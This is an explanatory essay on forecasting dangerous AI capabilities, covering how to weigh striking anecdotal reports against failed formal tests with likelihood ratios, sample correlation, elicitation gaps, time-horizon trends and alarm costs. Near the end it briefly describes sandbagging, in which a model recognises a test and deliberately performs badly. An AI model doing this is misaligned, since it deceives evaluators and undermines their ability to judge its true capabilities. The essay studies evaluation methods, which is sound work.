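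Trends also seem to help people who use them. The forecasters in the 2025 survey were further off on Cybench than on the other four tests. Epoch AI read some forecasters' reasons and found that several had discussed how hard the test was instead of extending its past scores.

A forecaster has to decide which trend to extend. METR first put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. From there, the horizon would reach about 10 hours by November 2026 if it doubled every seven months, the long-run rate, or about 24 hours if it doubled every 135 days, the rate in 2025. METR then measured up to 27 hours, which favours the faster trend. But if the starting point is METR's revised figure for GPT-5, the two forecasts become 16 and 37 hours, and neither is clearly better. The tasks had also changed, which makes the comparison rougher.

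Todd's early forecasts were often halfway between the slower and faster trends, and they turned out too low. The recent, faster trend looks like the right choice only because progress did not slow down again, and before 2026 it was reasonable to think that it might.

Revenue grew faster than even the recent trend. Many people in the 2025 survey expected it to double or triple in a year. Tripling Epoch AI's corrected figure of $6.4 billion for the end of 2024 gives $19.2 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Mythos Preview was also about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend line for hacking ability. Trends are good for correcting the feeling that progress must be about to stop, but they won't predict a jump.

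A single test result has a different weakness: it describes one model on one date. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt at AISI's Zero Energy network, and OpenAI's next major model succeeded in every completed run. Anyone who took the earlier failure to describe AI in general was out of date within months. Tracking completed attacks over time would not have helped either, because the count would have stayed at zero until the first success. Evaluators can only see such a change coming if they record how far each failed attempt got.

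## How to weigh a striking report against a test result

Suppose a model fails a formal test for a dangerous capability, and a week later a security researcher reports watching the same model do what it failed to do in the test. A forecaster can use both pieces of evidence to estimate the probability that the model has the capability, weighing each by how often such evidence appears when a model has the capability compared with when it lacks it. The record of past disputes is too small and selective to supply those frequencies, so the probabilities and costs in the worked examples below are illustrative.

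### From a failed test to a new probability

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. To update on new evidence, a forecaster multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the model has the ability than if it lacks it.

Say the forecaster starts at 30%. A model with the ability would still fail this test 40% of the time, because the tools are poor or the budget is small. A model without it would fail 95% of the time and pass the other 5% through a leaked answer or a scoring error. After a failure, the odds are

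$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times \frac{0.40}{0.95} = 0.18$$

which is a probability of about 15% ($0.18 / 1.18$). Now suppose that the researcher's report is independent of the test and six times as likely if the ability exists. The odds rise to 1.08 and the probability to about 52%.

A pass would have changed the forecaster's estimate much more than the failure did. A model with the ability passes 60% of the time and one without it 5%, so a pass would have multiplied the odds by 12 and raised the probability from 30% to 84%. The failure divided the odds by only 2.4.

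The result depends heavily on the 40%:

| Chance that a model with the ability fails the test | Probability after the failure | Probability after the report as well |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 12% |
| 40% | 15% | 52% |
| 80% | 27% | 68% |

Someone who thinks the test was hopeless should go back to 30%, but no higher.

Evaluators could measure the values in the first column instead of leaving forecasters to guess them. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the ability and counting how often the procedure reveals it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the result.

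How often a test wrongly flags acceptable models matters as much as how often it misses dangerous ones. Kaur writes about red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Suppose a team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. If the team succeeds against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, the same failure cuts the odds by only a third, though the team could truthfully advertise a 90% success rate in both cases.

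### Reports and tests that repeat each other

Suppose a newspaper runs the researcher's story. The story reports the same observation, so multiplying by six again, which would raise the probability from 52% to 87%, would count that observation twice. If the newspaper would have run the story whether or not it was true, the article adds no evidence. If its reporter makes a few calls, and so publishes 90% of true stories and 80% of false ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.125 and the probability rises to 55%. The many later accounts of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign were similarly weak evidence, because they all relied on Anthropic's investigation. A second researcher who got the same result with separate access to the model would justify a factor much closer to six.

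Failed tests can also repeat the same evidence. Two independent failures would lower the forecaster's probability from 30% to 7%. But if the 40% miss rate comes entirely from a bug in the scaffold, a second run with the same scaffold will hit the same bug, and the probability will stay at 15%, where it was after the first failure.

The same problem arises within a single test when many of the questions are variations on a few templates. Kaur applies a standard correction:

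$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $m$ is the size of each group of similar questions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 250 questions provide about as much information as 74 independent ones. Kaur counts an expert who tries a hundred approaches, choosing each in light of the last, as having run one trial. A second trial requires someone to start from scratch.

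### One success among many attempts

A striking report often comes from one person among many who tried. If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time and people try it 200 times, the chance of at least one success is 87% ($1 - 0.99^{200}$). The person who succeeds posts a video, and the others don't report their failures. A model that succeeds half the time would almost certainly lead to a video as well, so the video hardly helps distinguish the two models.

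It seems to be much better evidence that the model can do the task at all. But a large number of attempts also produces more false successes. Suppose that one attempt in 200 looks like a success when it isn't, perhaps because the model copied the answer from a website. The table compares a model that really succeeds 1% of the time with one that never does:

| Situation | Chance of an apparent success if the ability is real | If it is absent | Likelihood ratio |
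|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1.5% | 0.5% | 3 |
| 200 attempts | 95% | 63% | 1.5 |
| 200 attempts, with checks that catch nine in ten false successes | 88% | 10% | 9 |

So the factor of six in the first example should depend on how many people were trying and whether anyone checked the report. With a popular public model, so many people are trying that someone will almost always have a striking report, and an unchecked one may deserve a factor barely above one.

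Evaluators also guard against flukes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* counts a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs. If each run had a 1% chance of a lucky success, this rule would wrongly credit the model on about one in 1,000 tasks, compared with about one in 20 if a single success were enough. But a model that could solve a task 20% of the time would fail to qualify 74% of the time. That is reasonable for comparing generations of models, the rule's original purpose. When the capability is dangerous, it makes more sense to read the record of the single success to find out whether it was genuine.

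### When one success is enough for harm

An attacker can tolerate a low success rate if attempts are cheap and failures have no consequences. In a note on ways of measuring ability, METR (2026) calculates the average cost of a success by dividing the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. At $10 an attempt and a 1% success rate, that average is $1,000, which many criminals would pay.

The formula assumes that the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting the defenders, which ends the attack. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts would then get in before alerting them only about 17% of the time, compared with 95% for a model that succeeds on half its attempts. The attacker also has to recognise a success, which is easy when the goal is to take over a computer but much harder when the goal is a correct scientific result.

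Reliability matters most in long projects where nobody checks each step. An AI with a 95% chance of getting each step right has about an 8% chance of completing a 50-step project. At 99% per step, the chance is about 60%. METR notes that an improvement from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than one from 40% to 45%, and suggests counting the "nines" of reliability, so that 90% is one nine and 99% is two. A single impressive run is therefore weak evidence that AI can do research unsupervised, though a bank may need to see only one genuine break-in to conclude that AI is a threat.

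### Turning underelicitation into months

A forecaster who suspects that a test showed too little may want to know how many months that is worth. Suppose that better testing multiplies a model's time horizon by $k$, and that horizons double every $d$ months. The model is then $\log_2 k$ doublings ahead of where the first test put it, and a forecast based on that test should move earlier by

$$\Delta t = d \times \log_2 k$$

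Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes two doublings, or 7.2 months, so a forecaster who expected a given horizon in December 2027 should now expect it around May 2027.

The answer depends on which trend continues. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days, or 6.4 months, for 2019 to 2025.

| Better testing multiplies the horizon by | Shift if horizons double every 3.6 months | Shift if they double every 6.4 months |
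|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 months | 6.4 months |
| 4 | 7.2 months | 12.9 months |
| 7 | 10.1 months | 18.1 months |

A poor test costs fewer months when progress is fast, which is less comforting than it sounds, because more happens in each month.

The formula assumes that better testing raises every model's horizon by the same factor. But when the AI Security Institute used a larger token budget on its hacking tasks, the leading horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14, and newer models gained more than older ones. The Decoder reports that the doubling time fell from 67–91 days to 40–50 days.

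Because the two trends have different doubling times, the size of the error depends on the horizon. Suppose the doubling time is roughly 72 days on the small-budget trend and 45 days on the large-budget trend. The small-budget trend would take about 200 days to get from 2 hours to 14, where the large-budget trend already is, so it dates a 14-hour horizon about six and a half months too late. It would take about 406 days to reach 100 hours, compared with 128 on the large-budget trend, an error of about nine months. Retesting older models is a better way to date when a past horizon was reached than applying the newest model's gain to them, which would probably give too early a date.

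The formula also fails where the time-horizon scale is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so a slightly better scaffold could lift a model's horizon tenfold within that range. The formula would count this as a year of progress at the current rate.

Measurement error can be larger than the correction. The interval that Cotra quoted for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 13 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling, so a 7.2-month correction to that figure would mean little. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated for errors in the human times equals about four months in either direction.

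Some abilities have no suitable value of $k$ or $d$. Google's testers raised the best buffer-overflow score twentyfold in 2024, but a score is not a time horizon, so putting $k = 20$ into the formula would produce a meaningless 16 months. Judgment, such as choosing a research direction, has no established trend, and Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply there.

### Questions to ask of a report and of a test

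Most of what a forecaster needs in order to choose a likelihood ratio comes from five questions:

| | Of a report | Of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Which model was it, on what date and with what settings? | Was it the final model or an earlier checkpoint, and were its safeguards on? |
| Budget | How much time, money and expert help did it take? | Which tools and how many tokens did the model have, and was its score still rising at the limit? |
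| Attempts | How often did this person try, and how many other people were trying? | How many independent runs were there, and how many succeeded? |
| Who checked | Has anyone else seen the full record or repeated the result? | Did people read the transcripts, and what could outside testers publish? |
| Who gains | Would this person have said the same if it were false? | Does the tester profit from a particular result or depend on the developer's goodwill? |

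Published work often leaves these questions unanswered. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full stated when testing took place, and they proposed a 13-item checklist for reporting such details. On budgets, Stelling and colleagues looked for evidence that companies put as much effort into elicitation as a likely attacker would. They gave one company 75% on this criterion because its policy linked its elicitation effort to that of likely attackers, but they wanted it to state what resources it assumed attackers would have.

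Even an exact count of attempts can mislead. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model that gave a harmful answer to four of 328 test prompts. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful answers, so a reader can't work out how often a user would receive one.

Checking transcripts can show whether a model failed a test because it lacked the capability or for some other reason. AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from its own safety tests and found that some contained refusals and faulty tool use. Outside checkers also need to be able to say what they had to leave out. When METR studied research at Anthropic, it had the right to disclose whether any finding depended significantly on what the company had removed, so readers can at least tell which conclusions they are taking on trust.

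AISI's account of its Zero Energy range answers the questions about versions, safeguards and attempts directly.

A motive to make a claim matters only if it makes someone more likely to make the claim when it is false. If a company would announce an impressive ability 90% of the time when it is real and 45% of the time when it is not, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the company would admit an embarrassing ability 30% of the time when it is real and 3% of the time when it is not, an admission is rarer but stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10.

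### Should a forecaster trust tests over anecdotes?

The best argument for tests is that they count failures, so an evaluator can work out how much evidence a negative result provides. Kaur calculates this for a test of 520 independent prompts, comparing a model that gives harmful output 1% of the time with one that gives it 0.5% of the time. If no prompt produces harmful output, the odds that the tested model is the safer one rise by a factor of about 14.

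Kaur correctly concludes that a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed harm in this case, but the test is more informative than that suggests. By the paper's formula, even a single harmful output in 520 prompts favours the safer model by a factor of about seven, because the more dangerous one would have produced five on average. An anecdote about that one output would alarm people even though the full count is reassuring.

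The advantage disappears when the harm is rare. A model that produces harmful output once in 10,000 prompts would pass the same test about 95% of the time. These calculations also concern how often a model does something. If the question is whether the model can do it at all, one success that others have reproduced outweighs a long run of failures.

Anecdotes also deserve attention because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, evaluators can only test for dangers they have thought of. Users try things that nobody planned, so a report may be the first sign of an ability that no test covers. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart argue that extra training may overcome this where people can supply examples of the right answer, but that people can't supply examples of an attack no human has invented. A positive control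 would not expose sandbagging if the reference model tried its best and the new one did not.

Tests can also make a model look more useful than it is. METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole than when a program scores it. So a user who complains that a high-scoring model produces unusable code may be right.

It is reasonable to rely on tests to judge how often a model succeeds and how fast models are improving. It is also reasonable to accept a well-checked report that a model has an ability, even if the model failed a test for it. An unchecked report is mainly a reason to run another test.

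### The costs of a false alarm and of a late one

A forecaster who has reached 52%, or 15%, still has to decide whether that is high enough to act on. If a late alarm costs $L$ times as much as a false one, precautions are worth taking when the probability is above

$$p^* = \frac{1}{1+L}$$

If a late alarm is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 33%. In the first example, the failed test left the probability at 15%, which would justify standing down, and the researcher's report would reverse that decision. If a late alarm is ten times as bad, the threshold is 9%, so the precautions should have stayed in place even after the failed test, and the report doesn't change the decision. If a false alarm is twice as bad as a late one, the threshold is 67%, and the report is not enough to justify precautions.

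The same reasoning shows how sensitive a test must be before a model's failure can reassure anyone. If the chance that the model has the ability is 30% before the test, and a late alarm is ten times as bad as a false one, a model with the ability must fail no more than 22% of the time. If a late alarm is a hundred times as bad, the limit is about 2%. Few evaluators could show that their tests are that sensitive, and none could without a positive control.

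Extra monitoring or a second round of tests is a small burden, so it makes sense even if the dangerous capability is unlikely. Withholding a model makes sense only at a higher probability, because it delays the model's benefits, including to people who would use it to defend networks. OpenAI chose a precaution between these two for Astra in August 2026, when it paused only the internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. An alarm can also come too late to fix the problem. Although a company can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own servers, it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

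False alarms may also lead people to ignore the next warning. A policy of acting on a 10% probability will look foolish nine times out of ten, even if it is correct. Forecasters can limit this effect by publishing the probability with each warning, so that others can check whether events rated at 10% happen about a tenth of the time.

When the probability is 52%, the most useful next step is often a better test. Suppose a new test has a stronger scaffold and a larger budget, so that a model with the ability fails only 10% of the time and a model without it passes 5% of the time. If the new test doesn't share the old one's faults, a pass would raise the probability to 95% and a failure would lower it to 10%. If a late alarm is ten times as harmful as a false one, 10% would still be just above the threshold for keeping the precautions.
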